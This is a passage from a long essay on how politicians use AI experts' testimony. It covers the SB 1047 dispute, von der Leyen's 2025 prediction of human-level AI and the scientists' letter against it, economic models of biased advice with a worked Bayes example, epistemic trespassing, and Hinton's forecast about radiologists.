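The list of names made the dispute look like a split among scientists over how dangerous AI is. LeCun and Hinton do disagree about that, but Li's objections were mostly about what the bill required and how companies would respond to it. One question was whether the shutdown duty covered copies that other people had downloaded. That depended on the bill's wording, and the final text limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. Another was whether the threat of lawsuits would make developers stop releasing open models. An economist or a product liability lawyer could have answered both questions better than any of the scientists Pelosi and Wiener cited.

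The AI companies' positions are further evidence that the dispute was largely about law. Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Dario Amodei had also signed the statement. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, thought California should probably pass the bill. All three men had publicly warned about catastrophic risk, but they or their companies took three different positions on the bill. Knowing that an expert feared AI was therefore little help in predicting that expert's view of SB 1047, and even less help in judging whether the bill was good.

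### Von der Leyen's claims of 2023 and 2025

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and mentioned none who disagreed. Her proposals were much milder than the warning. She urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as soon as possible, and she offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. Her third proposal, a global panel on AI's risks and benefits modelled on the one that reports to governments on climate science, was the only one that had much to do with finding out whether the warning was right.

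Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, treats the speech as a success for corporate lobbying. Tobacco companies used to fend off regulation by asking for more research into present harms. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention to enormous future harms, so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the companies seem to be the only ones able to manage the danger. He notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, that von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules soon after quoting the statement, and that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

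The order of events fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between 2021 and 2023 and frightened people. He attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Hinton and Bengio signed it first, and neither ran an AI company.

Von der Leyen's second claim drew far more criticism, although it took up only two sentences of a budget speech. On 20 May 2025 she told the EU's annual budget conference that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The full text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), shows that she was arguing for more room in the budget to respond to surprises. About 90% of the EU budget is committed in advance, and less than 4% is flexible. She gave AI as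 one example of a surprise, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. Her argument needed only the point that nobody can foresee where technology will be in seven years, so she could have left out the date.

### Where the date came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group in Dublin, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It referred to professional knowledge and scientific literature, and named Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Commission also supplied the quotations that had prompted the claim.

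The three executives had made different forecasts. Amodei wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build human-level AI, a claim about method that gives no year. Huang guessed in 2024 that within about five years AI would pass any test people could set it. Only Amodei's date matches von der Leyen's "next year", and he presented it as a possibility, while she said "we expect".

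Bengio's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because he had no product to promote. But in 2023 he gave the US Senate a range of a few years to two decades, which is very different from a forecast for 2026.

The Commission's reply also contained a link that appeared to come from ChatGPT. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman about disclosure, and RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports the Commission's answer that its staff use AI daily, always with human oversight. The link also raises doubt about whether the Commission had its sources before the speech, since an official who already had them would hardly need a chatbot to find them three months later. But someone may only have been looking up the address of a page they knew.

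### The scientists' letter and the Commission's answer

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen, demanding that she retract the statement, check AI companies' marketing claims with care in future, and seek impartial scientific evidence. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, and the number passed 200 within a week. The signatories worked in computer science, cognitive science, psychology, sociology and ethics, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

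A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces a long extract from the letter. The signatories described the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They thought that a Commission president who repeated them would damage Europe's reputation as a source of reliable knowledge and help inflate a financial bubble. They also worried about the Commission's staff, who need to be able to doubt a sales pitch because the Commission both buys AI systems and regulates the companies that sell them.

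The extract names Amodei, Huang and Altman as the people the Commission relied on, but not Bengio. Leaving him out made the case look neater than it was, because the charge of profit-seeking does not fit him. The signatories introduced themselves as "experts in artificial intelligence (AI) and its societal impacts". They were asking von der Leyen to prefer one set of credentials to another, so their own interests and expertise deserve the same scrutiny as the executives'. They had no shares in AI companies to protect, but many had built careers on criticising the industry's claims, and a psychologist or a sociologist has no special skill in forecasting what next year's models will do.

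*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), by two of the letter's authors, sets out the costs of such claims. It cites about €7 million over three years for the Commission's text-generating tool, nearly €200 million of cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, and the EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity. But the cloud payments date from 2020 to 2024, so a speech in 2025 cannot have caused them. The paper's better evidence comes from the AI Continent plan, where the Commission says it expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Von der Leyen's remark evidently reflected a belief already present in official policy.

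The Commission neither withdrew the statement nor defended it. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, its spokesperson said that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planning should stay flexible. The reply is partly fair, because von der Leyen had said "approach" and some reports changed this to "reach". But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction in ordinary English, and the spokesperson replaced it with a much safer claim.

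### Badly sourced, or false?

The signatories called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". "Unscientific" is a criticism of how the Commission came to believe the statement, while "inaccurate" is a claim about AI that nobody could settle in November 2025, because the year in question had not begun. A forecast may still come true even if a politician took it from someone selling the product, and careful research does not guarantee that a forecast will be right.

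The sourcing was poor. Three of the four people named had companies that gain when governments and investors expect rapid progress. The Commission also had a better source available. In January 2025 a large international group of experts, chaired by Bengio and including an EU nominee, had published the *International AI Safety Report*. The group was close to the panel von der Leyen had asked for in 2023. The report said that progress over the coming years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. A speechwriter using it would have had to write that progress "may" be rapid, but the budget argument would have worked just as well.

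The signatories did much worse on accuracy, because the claim that AI would "approach" human reasoning in 2026 turned out to be an understatement in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude and it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

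Results in other areas are less even. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users. Von der Leyen would have been wrong if she had meant that AI would match people at every kind of reasoning. Her spokesperson denied that she meant this, and she was right on the weaker reading.

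The executives forecast 2026 better than the scientists who accused them of marketing. That should count in Amodei's favour, since his date was the one that held up. It does less to defend the Commission. The head of a company that is raising money has a reason to announce that human-level AI is near whether or not it is, and nothing in the reported reply shows how officials had tried to check whether the claim was true. The signatories were also wrong to conclude from the executives' motives that their claims were false, since those motives were only a reason to look for other evidence.

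Mathematicians came close to the same mistake in June 2026 with the Leiden Declaration, which more than 2,300 people have endorsed, according to Leiden University (2026). The declaration warns governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, because developers have a commercial incentive to overstate them and publish "on market timelines", according to a news report quoted by Mind Matters. The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, a former Dutch education minister, backed the declaration, though he described mathematics as one of the fields that AI is changing most.

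Five months later the warning about ability looked badly out of date, but the remark about timing did not, because Anthropic released the Riemann proof the day after its shares began trading. The company's motives hardly matter for the proof, since a computer can check it. A politician who can't read Lean still has to take someone's word for the result, but can rely on people outside Anthropic who have run the check. Nobody can check a forecast this way until its date arrives.

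### The same sources in 2026

In September 2026 von der Leyen relied on the company heads again, this time openly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, reports that von der Leyen told Parliament the chief executives of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on AI that improves itself. She deferred to them, arguing that if the people developing the technology thought this work should slow down, politicians should think so too.

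Her sources were in some ways better than in 2025, because a call for a slowdown is less obviously self-serving than a prediction of astonishing progress, which also serves as advertising. But Amodei had also asked Washington to exempt the companies from competition law so that they could coordinate, which could benefit the leading firms. The chief executives did not all agree, either. Mark Zuckerberg had argued the day before the speech that competition already gives companies a reason to build AI safely.

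Von der Leyen had interests as well. In the same speech she said that Europe need not develop the most advanced AI to profit from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026) note in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* that this was a marked change from 2025. A slowdown at the frontier harms a region with few leading AI companies much less than it harms the United States, so she had little to lose by accepting the executives' advice.

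She promised to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts, but gave no date and named no companies. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech's initiatives, also lists work with partner countries on evaluating models, verification and early warning. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) names Canada and the UK among those partners. If that work goes ahead, the Commission will have its own test results to compare with what the executives tell it, which is roughly what the scientists asked for in November 2025.

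## When trust in an expert is justified, and why it spreads beyond the expert's field

Von der Leyen argued in September 2026 that if the people building AI want to slow down, politicians should want it too. This reasoning holds only if the builders would probably not be calling for a slowdown if there were no danger. A politician who cannot inspect an AI model can still consider whether that is true, because it depends on what the builders know and what they stand to gain. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

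### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages. In their model, an expert knows a number that a decision maker does not, such as the size of a danger. The expert sends a message about it, and the decision maker then takes an action that affects them both.

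Economics teachers often use a simple version in which the danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The legislator wants rules as strict as the danger, so a danger of 0.4 calls for rules of 0.4. The expert is more cautious and always wants rules 0.1 stricter. If the legislator took precise figures at face value, the expert would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. A legislator who realized this would subtract 0.1, the expert would add more to compensate, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

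The expert can credibly give only a vaguer message, saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The legislator responds by setting rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would like rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so an expert who sees a lower or higher danger gains nothing by using the wrong word. If the expert wanted rules at least 0.25 stricter than the legislator does, even these two words would carry no information.

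In general, the expert reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the listener learns more when they want similar things. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, explains that the expert can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but that the listener might as well not listen if their interests are directly opposed.

This can happen even when the expert isn't greedy. Bengio told US senators that he leaned towards prudence because the possible harm was so great. A senator who is willing to run more risk has to discount Bengio's wording for that reason alone, even though Bengio has no product to sell. The model may also help explain why joint warnings are so vague, although any text that hundreds of people will sign tends to be vague.

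Real legislators have a harder task than the legislator in the model because they don't know exactly how far an expert's wishes differ from their own. Chung and Harbaugh tested a related game on volunteers, in which an expert recommended one of two options and earned nothing if the decision maker refused both. When decision makers knew that the expert earned more from one option, they partly discounted a recommendation for it. But experts with no such bias also tended to recommend whatever the decision maker already favoured, and decision makers discounted that advice as well. Publishing every witness's shareholdings would therefore help a committee but wouldn't guarantee honest advice, because an expert invited by a senator may recommend what the senator already favours even with no money at stake.

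### When a biased adviser is worth hearing

In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert challenged the common view that good advisers are neutral with a model of how a rational politician uses imperfect advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied his idea to foreign policy. She argued that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to the harm a plan could do in a way that a neutral adviser's opinion cannot.

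Sanders learned little about his bill to ban superintelligence when people who had already signed a call for such a ban supported it. He could have learned more from Brendan Steinhauser, who asked for a more measured approach even though his advocacy group also fears superintelligence. A senator who doubts the danger should likewise pay most attention when someone who usually opposes regulation asks for it.

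Calvert also drew a less comfortable conclusion, that it can be rational for politicians to seek out advisers who share their leanings. Letterie and Swank (1997) built on his model in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*. To illustrate, suppose a senator values a bill at 0.2 plus some unknown effect, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. An adviser with the same leaning, who can see the effect, supports the bill whenever the effect is better than −0.2, which is exactly when the senator would want it. A hostile adviser, who values the bill at −0.7 plus the same effect, objects unless the effect exceeds 0.7, which means objecting in 85% of cases. After an objection the average effect is −0.15, so the senator still expects the bill to be worth 0.05 and goes ahead.

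This argument is a fair defence of Sanders for ignoring industry lobbyists, and of industry's friends in Congress for ignoring Max Tegmark. It holds only if the friendly adviser can see the effect and the senator is willing to hear "no" from that adviser.

### One example by Bayes' rule

When an expert is strongly biased and loses nothing by speaking, credibility has to come from something other than the expert's word. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) note that most research on very biased experts looks for it in messages that the expert must give something up to send. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference such a sacrifice can make. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

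Suppose 1,000 technologies look alike to a legislator and 50 of them are gravely dangerous, so each has a 5% chance of being dangerous. One speaker gains by warning, perhaps through donations or publicity, and has an 80% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it is not. That speaker would warn about 40 of the 50 dangerous technologies and 570 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 610 warnings would be right, so hearing one raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 6.6%.

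Another speaker, who loses by warning, warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. This speaker would warn about 30 dangerous technologies and 95 safe ones, so a warning raises the chance that a technology is dangerous to 24%. A second, independent warning from someone who also loses by warning would leave 18 dangerous technologies and 9.5 safe ones, raising the chance to about 65%. The legislator would learn as much from one warning by a person who loses by it as from between six and seven independent warnings by people who gain.

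The same arithmetic applies to experts who reassure. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that their incentives mirror those of the people who warn.

| What the legislator hears | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Chance of grave danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from someone who gains by it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.6% |
| A warning from someone who loses by it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24% |
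| Two independent warnings from people who lose by it | 0.36 | 0.01 | 65% |
| A warning from someone who loses by it, plus a follower's signature | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24% |
| A reassurance from someone who gains by it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| A reassurance from someone who loses by it | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9% |

Someone who signs a warning only because they follow another expert adds no support to it, since they would have signed whether the expert was right or wrong. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) shows this in *Experts* with the case of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, if they are just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. A second person's agreement adds support if they have separate evidence, or if they have examined the first person's reasons and would have noticed a mistake.

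Most signatories of AI warnings fall somewhere between a disciple and an independent witness. An employee of Google and an employee of Anthropic who both signed *Pacing the Frontier* have seen different unreleased models, but they may have read the same essays about what those models mean. Suppose that, once the first person has warned, the second is only twice as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it is not, instead of six times as likely. The second warning then raises the chance that the danger is real from 24% to 39%, instead of to 65%. A list of 1,386 names is therefore stronger evidence than one name, but far less than 1,386 times as strong.

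Legislators also have to consider how many insiders could have warned, which matters as much as what any one of them gave up by warning. Suppose that twenty insiders would each lose by speaking out, with the probabilities above. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one of them warns is 88%. A senator who hears only that "an insider" has come forward should therefore raise the estimated probability of danger from 5% to less than 6%.

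### Hinton, departing employees and company heads

Politicians often treat Hinton's departure from Google as a sacrifice. He left to speak freely, and in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* he explains that he could not do so while Google was paying him. But he was 75 and said it was time to retire, so he probably gave up little that he still wanted. His departure is useful because it removed a reason for him to keep quiet, but it doesn't show that he was willing to give up much to warn people.

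Hinton applied the same reasoning to his praise. TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023) reports that he told the BBC he had some good things to say about Google, and that they would be more credible if he did not work there. His warnings do have a personal downside, because they cast doubt on the value of his life's work, but they have also brought him a far larger audience than his work on neural networks ever did.

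Employees who give up shares make a clearer sacrifice. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (Kevin Roose, 2024) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but his choice still counts as evidence because he expected the loss when he refused. Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned. Technology companies usually hand over no shares in an employee's first year, so he may have given up mainly the chance to receive shares later. That chance was valuable because the largest share offering on record was two months away.

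A sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right. People who sincerely hold a mistaken view will make sacrifices for it too, especially if most of their colleagues share it. The figure of 0.1 in the worked example rests on the assumption that few insiders would come to fear a harmless technology. If the true figure were 0.3, because people throughout a laboratory had persuaded each other to fear it, the same warning would raise an initial estimate of 5% to less than 10%.

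It is unclear which row of the table applies to company heads. A warning from Amodei can lower Anthropic's share price and invite regulation, but it can also make the company's product sound powerful and lead to rules that only rich firms can afford to follow. The best a legislator can do is judge each proposal separately. Amodei asks for outside evaluators with employee-level access, who would embarrass Anthropic if its safeguards were poor. He also asks for an exemption from competition law, which would obviously benefit Anthropic, and his fear of AI does little to support that request.

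### Goldman's five tests

Goldman lists five things a layperson can look at when judging experts: each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree, how people who know the field rate the expert's competence (including through degrees and prizes), the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record.

Laypeople can seldom follow a technical argument, but they can watch experts debate. Goldman thinks an expert who answers every objection, when the other leaves several unanswered, has given some evidence of knowing more. He warns that quick, smooth delivery is poor evidence of expertise because it can be coached. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects a well-prepared debater to seem more impressive than any real expert who is not also good at debating.

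Credentials do little to settle the dispute over AI, in which three winners of the same Turing Award disagree. Levy points out that this is normal in long-running disputes. The physicist Frederick Seitz, for example, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences when he lent his standing to doubts about climate change.

Goldman cites evidence that money influences experts' conclusions. In a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. He worries more about a bias that a whole research community shares, because every expert an outsider might consult would have it. A field that competes for funds may habitually exaggerate how strong its evidence is. Competition for funds gives machine learning researchers a motive to exaggerate what AI can do,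 and AI safety researchers a motive to exaggerate what could go wrong.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. People without training can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, any official can now compare Amodei's 2024 suggestion that powerful AI might arrive in 2026 with what AI did in 2026. But officials can't check a forecast of human extinction this way in time for the result to be useful.

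According to *Too humble for words*, expert judgment is reliable in fields where events quickly and clearly expose wrong predictions and where researchers can isolate causes. Predictions about superintelligence do not meet that condition, but much of the daily work of machine learning does, since an engineer who expects a change to improve a model can usually find out within days whether it did.

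Levy mainly objects that laypeople lack the expertise needed to apply the tests properly. An outsider cannot tell how far scientists ought to depend on one another, or whether government grants distort their judgment as much as oil company money does. So people mostly trust the experts endorsed by a newspaper or university they already trust. Those who started with bad sources stay misled even if they check credentials carefully.

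This argument is persuasive for a citizen with a search engine, but a legislature can also put witnesses under oath, require them to disclose their holdings, and pay people to keep a record of past forecasts. Levy himself recommends building institutions that make reliable experts easier to recognise, and a legislature is one of the few bodies that can do so.

### Epistemic trespassing

Justified trust in an expert covers only what that expert knows. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes experts who pass judgment on questions in fields where they lack expertise. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found it did not have the effects he promised. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud, and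 vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign.

Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions require evidence or skills from several fields, and he calls these hybridized questions. To explain what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need geology and climatology as well as the study of fossils. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hybridized question too, because answering it requires biology and the study of international politics as well as machine learning. An expert in only one of these fields who answers the whole question confidently is trespassing on the others.

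According to Ballantyne, experts who trespass on another field have three possible defences: the field has nothing relevant to offer, their own evidence already settles the matter, or their skills carry over. He doubts that any of these works often, and cites psychology research on the third. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth, so skills do sometimes carry over to a similar task. But people who had solved a puzzle about radiation treatment failed to solve the same puzzle when it was presented as a story about an army. And when researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, about three quarters of them calculated an answer, using a skill that had worked for them in other mathematics problems.

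Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other field, work with people who know it, or say less. An expert can also speak conditionally. For example, Hinton can tell a committee that if companies use current methods to build systems smarter than people, nobody will know how to control them. He can then let someone who has studied treaties address whether a treaty could stop those companies.

In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) argues that Ballantyne's account has several limitations, including that it does not explain what is wrong with trespassing when the trespassers do not admit to it. DiPaolo therefore places the fault in how experts treat other people. Trespassers abuse the authority that their expertise gives them and neglect how vulnerable novices are to it. This account fits politics better. If Hinton voices a rash opinion about arms control at dinner, he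 harms hardly anyone, but senators who cannot tell where his field ends may act on the same opinion.

Some philosophers would be much stricter. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses in court must not testify outside their expertise, even if they say they are doing so, and that judges should exclude witnesses who recognisably do. Congressional hearings have no judge to exclude them. A committee that adopted the rule would also struggle to find anyone who could discuss the danger of AI as a whole.

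That difficulty leads to the best reply to the charge of trespassing. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. No university department has authority over the question of what a superintelligence would do, and nobody has observed one. Hinton cannot be trespassing when he addresses that question, because nobody has a better claim to expertise on it. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) calls for a more charitable view of trespassers in general.

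If this reply is right, Hinton isn't intruding on anyone else's field, but he also has less authority. People defer to a surgeon because surgery is an established field with results that others can check. If no such field exists for the long-term effects of AI, then nobody deserves that kind of deference on the subject, including the economists and philosophers who tell Hinton to keep to neural networks. In this respect, LeCun's confidence that humanity will survive is no better founded than Hinton's fear that it may not.

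Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders can justify their judgments more often than most philosophers allow, provided they know when and to whom they should defer. A legislator can apply this standard by looking for signs that an expert merits deference. Bengio's work as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, which has contributors from many disciplines, is a good sign. It is a bad sign when a witness answers questions about chips, treaties, unemployment and consciousness with equal confidence.

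### Why the trust spreads anyway

Journalists have good reasons to keep calling the same people. Rae Goodell studied American scientists who had become public figures, including Pauling, for *The Visible Scientists* (1977). They tended to be articulate and colourful, to court controversy on a topical subject, and to have a solid reputation from earlier research. Only the reputation has anything to do with knowledge, and it comes from the earlier research rather than the subject the reporter is asking about. Nicknames in AI coverage also extend a reputation beyond the work that earned it. A reader who learns that Hinton is the "godfather of AI" and Fei-Fei Li its "godmother" will expect either of them to know what should happen to AI next.

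Fame may even be a slight sign that an expert is less reliable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues and somewhat less accurate. He suspected that people who explain everything by one big idea make better guests than people who qualify their claims. The relationship was modest, and his experts were not forecasting technology. The finding gives legislators a reason to stop treating fame as a credential, but no reason to prefer unknown experts.

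Public experts' careers also suffer little when their predictions are wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, another of Goodell's visible scientists, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. They did not, and in 1990 he received both a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology. The same is true of sceptics of AI risk. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year, and he remained Meta's chief AI scientist for nearly three years after that. There was nothing improper about these prizes and jobs, which rewarded other work. But a scientist who knows that a bad forecast will not harm their career has little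 reason to be careful with the next one.

Researchers can gain money and status by arguing either that AI risk is high or that it is low. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the public letters of 2023 and 2025, received cryptocurrency worth about $660 million from a single donor in 2021, as Brendan Bordelon reported in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024). Researchers who argue that the risk is high can find a salary and an audience there and at similar groups, while those who argue that it is low can find a bigger salary at a technology company or raise money for a start-up, as Li and LeCun both have. Pointing out an expert's motive therefore proves very little, unless someone can show that one side's incentives are stronger or the expert is arguing against their own interests.

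Politicians often want more from experts than information. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), the political scientist Christina Boswell studied how immigration authorities in Britain, Germany and the European Commission used research. Officials sometimes used it to adjust policy, but they also used it to make their organisation look competent and to support positions they already held. For those last two purposes, an expert's name can matter more than the findings. Newsom's three advisers let him look serious about safety while vetoing SB 1047, whatever they later recommended.

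In Letterie and Swank's model, a politician who also has to persuade a sceptical parliament should choose an adviser closer to the members whose votes decide the matter, even though the advice will be less useful. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a related choice between a loyal adviser who knows less and a better-informed one with a stronger bias. They find that as the informed adviser's bias grows, a leader may first drop the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful, and later replace the informed one too.

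This helps explain why Sanders, who distrusts billionaires, lists Elon Musk among the "AI experts". Musk can reach voters and Republicans who have never heard of Bengio. A politician who wants protection from criticism needs to cite someone the audience respects, and the politician has little reason to ask where that person's expertise ends. The journalist and the expert have little reason to raise the question either.

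### Hinton on radiologists

Machine learning researchers have gone beyond their expertise before. The speaker at a University of Queensland seminar mentioned people who had applied their AI skills in other fields, including medical trials, with bad results. The most famous case is Hinton's forecast at a Toronto conference in November 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

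The advice would have been sensible if the forecast had been right. An American doctor needs about five years of further training after medical school to become a radiologist, so students who started in 2016 would have qualified just as machines were forecast to overtake them. If hospitals had followed the advice and the forecast was wrong, a shortage of radiologists would have begun around 2021 and taken years to repair.

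They did not follow it, and demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that vacancies were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr found in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a 29% shortfall in 2024.

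Hinton was closer to the truth about AI's ability to read images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, doctors who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. But he misjudged the radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Hospitals also order more scans when reading them becomes quicker, and regulators and insurers still want a doctor to take responsibility. A health economist or hospital manager could have told him most of this in 2016.

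Hinton's remark probably did some harm even though no government acted on it. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students for a 2019 paper and found that anxiety about AI had put off about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice. The researchers could not say how much of that anxiety came from Hinton, but few people had expressed the idea more memorably.

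Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable defence of his forecast, but not of his advice, which depended on the timing.

Hinton expected AI to change hospitals sooner than it did, but in his own field it improved faster than he expected. When he left Google, he said he had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer believed it. A senator could fairly cite his prediction about radiologists as a reason to doubt his views on jobs, but not as proof that he always overestimates how fast AI will advance.

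## Experiments on how officials respond to experts

When a politician quotes Hinton, the public record seldom shows whether Hinton changed the politician's mind or only provided a useful quote. Experiments can partly answer that question. Researchers randomly divide officials into groups, send each group a different message and compare what the groups do next. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the messages.

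### Emails about AI to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the main experiment of this kind on AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, offering information about AI and a place at a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics.

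Expert information produced 28% more engagement than the control emails, and stories produced 34% more. The Schiffs conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, even on a subject as technical as AI. Legislators were equally interested in ethics and competition, whatever their party.

These percentages are relative to the control group, and Schiff and Schiff do not give that group's rate of engagement in their abstract or in their article for a London School of Economics blog. The number of extra offices that engaged depends on that rate. If 5 in every 100 control offices engaged, expert information raised the number to 6.4 and stories raised it to 6.7, so the think tank would have gained one or two extra readers for every hundred emails. If 20 in every 100 did, the numbers were about 26 and 27.

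Engagement meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending the webinar. People click on things they doubt as well as things they believe, and in many offices the person clicking may have been an aide. The control emails also offered less to click on, so part of the increase may have come simply from a fact sheet about AI being more interesting than a think tank's home page.

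The experiment also provides little evidence about the influence of famous experts. "Expert information" meant facts, and the same think tank sent every email, so the experiment did not compare the same message from a Nobel laureate and from a stranger. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more than the rest, which suggests that many were looking for a first introduction to the subject. By 2026 most had heard a lot about AI, so another fact sheet might have interested them less.

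### One sentence from university experts

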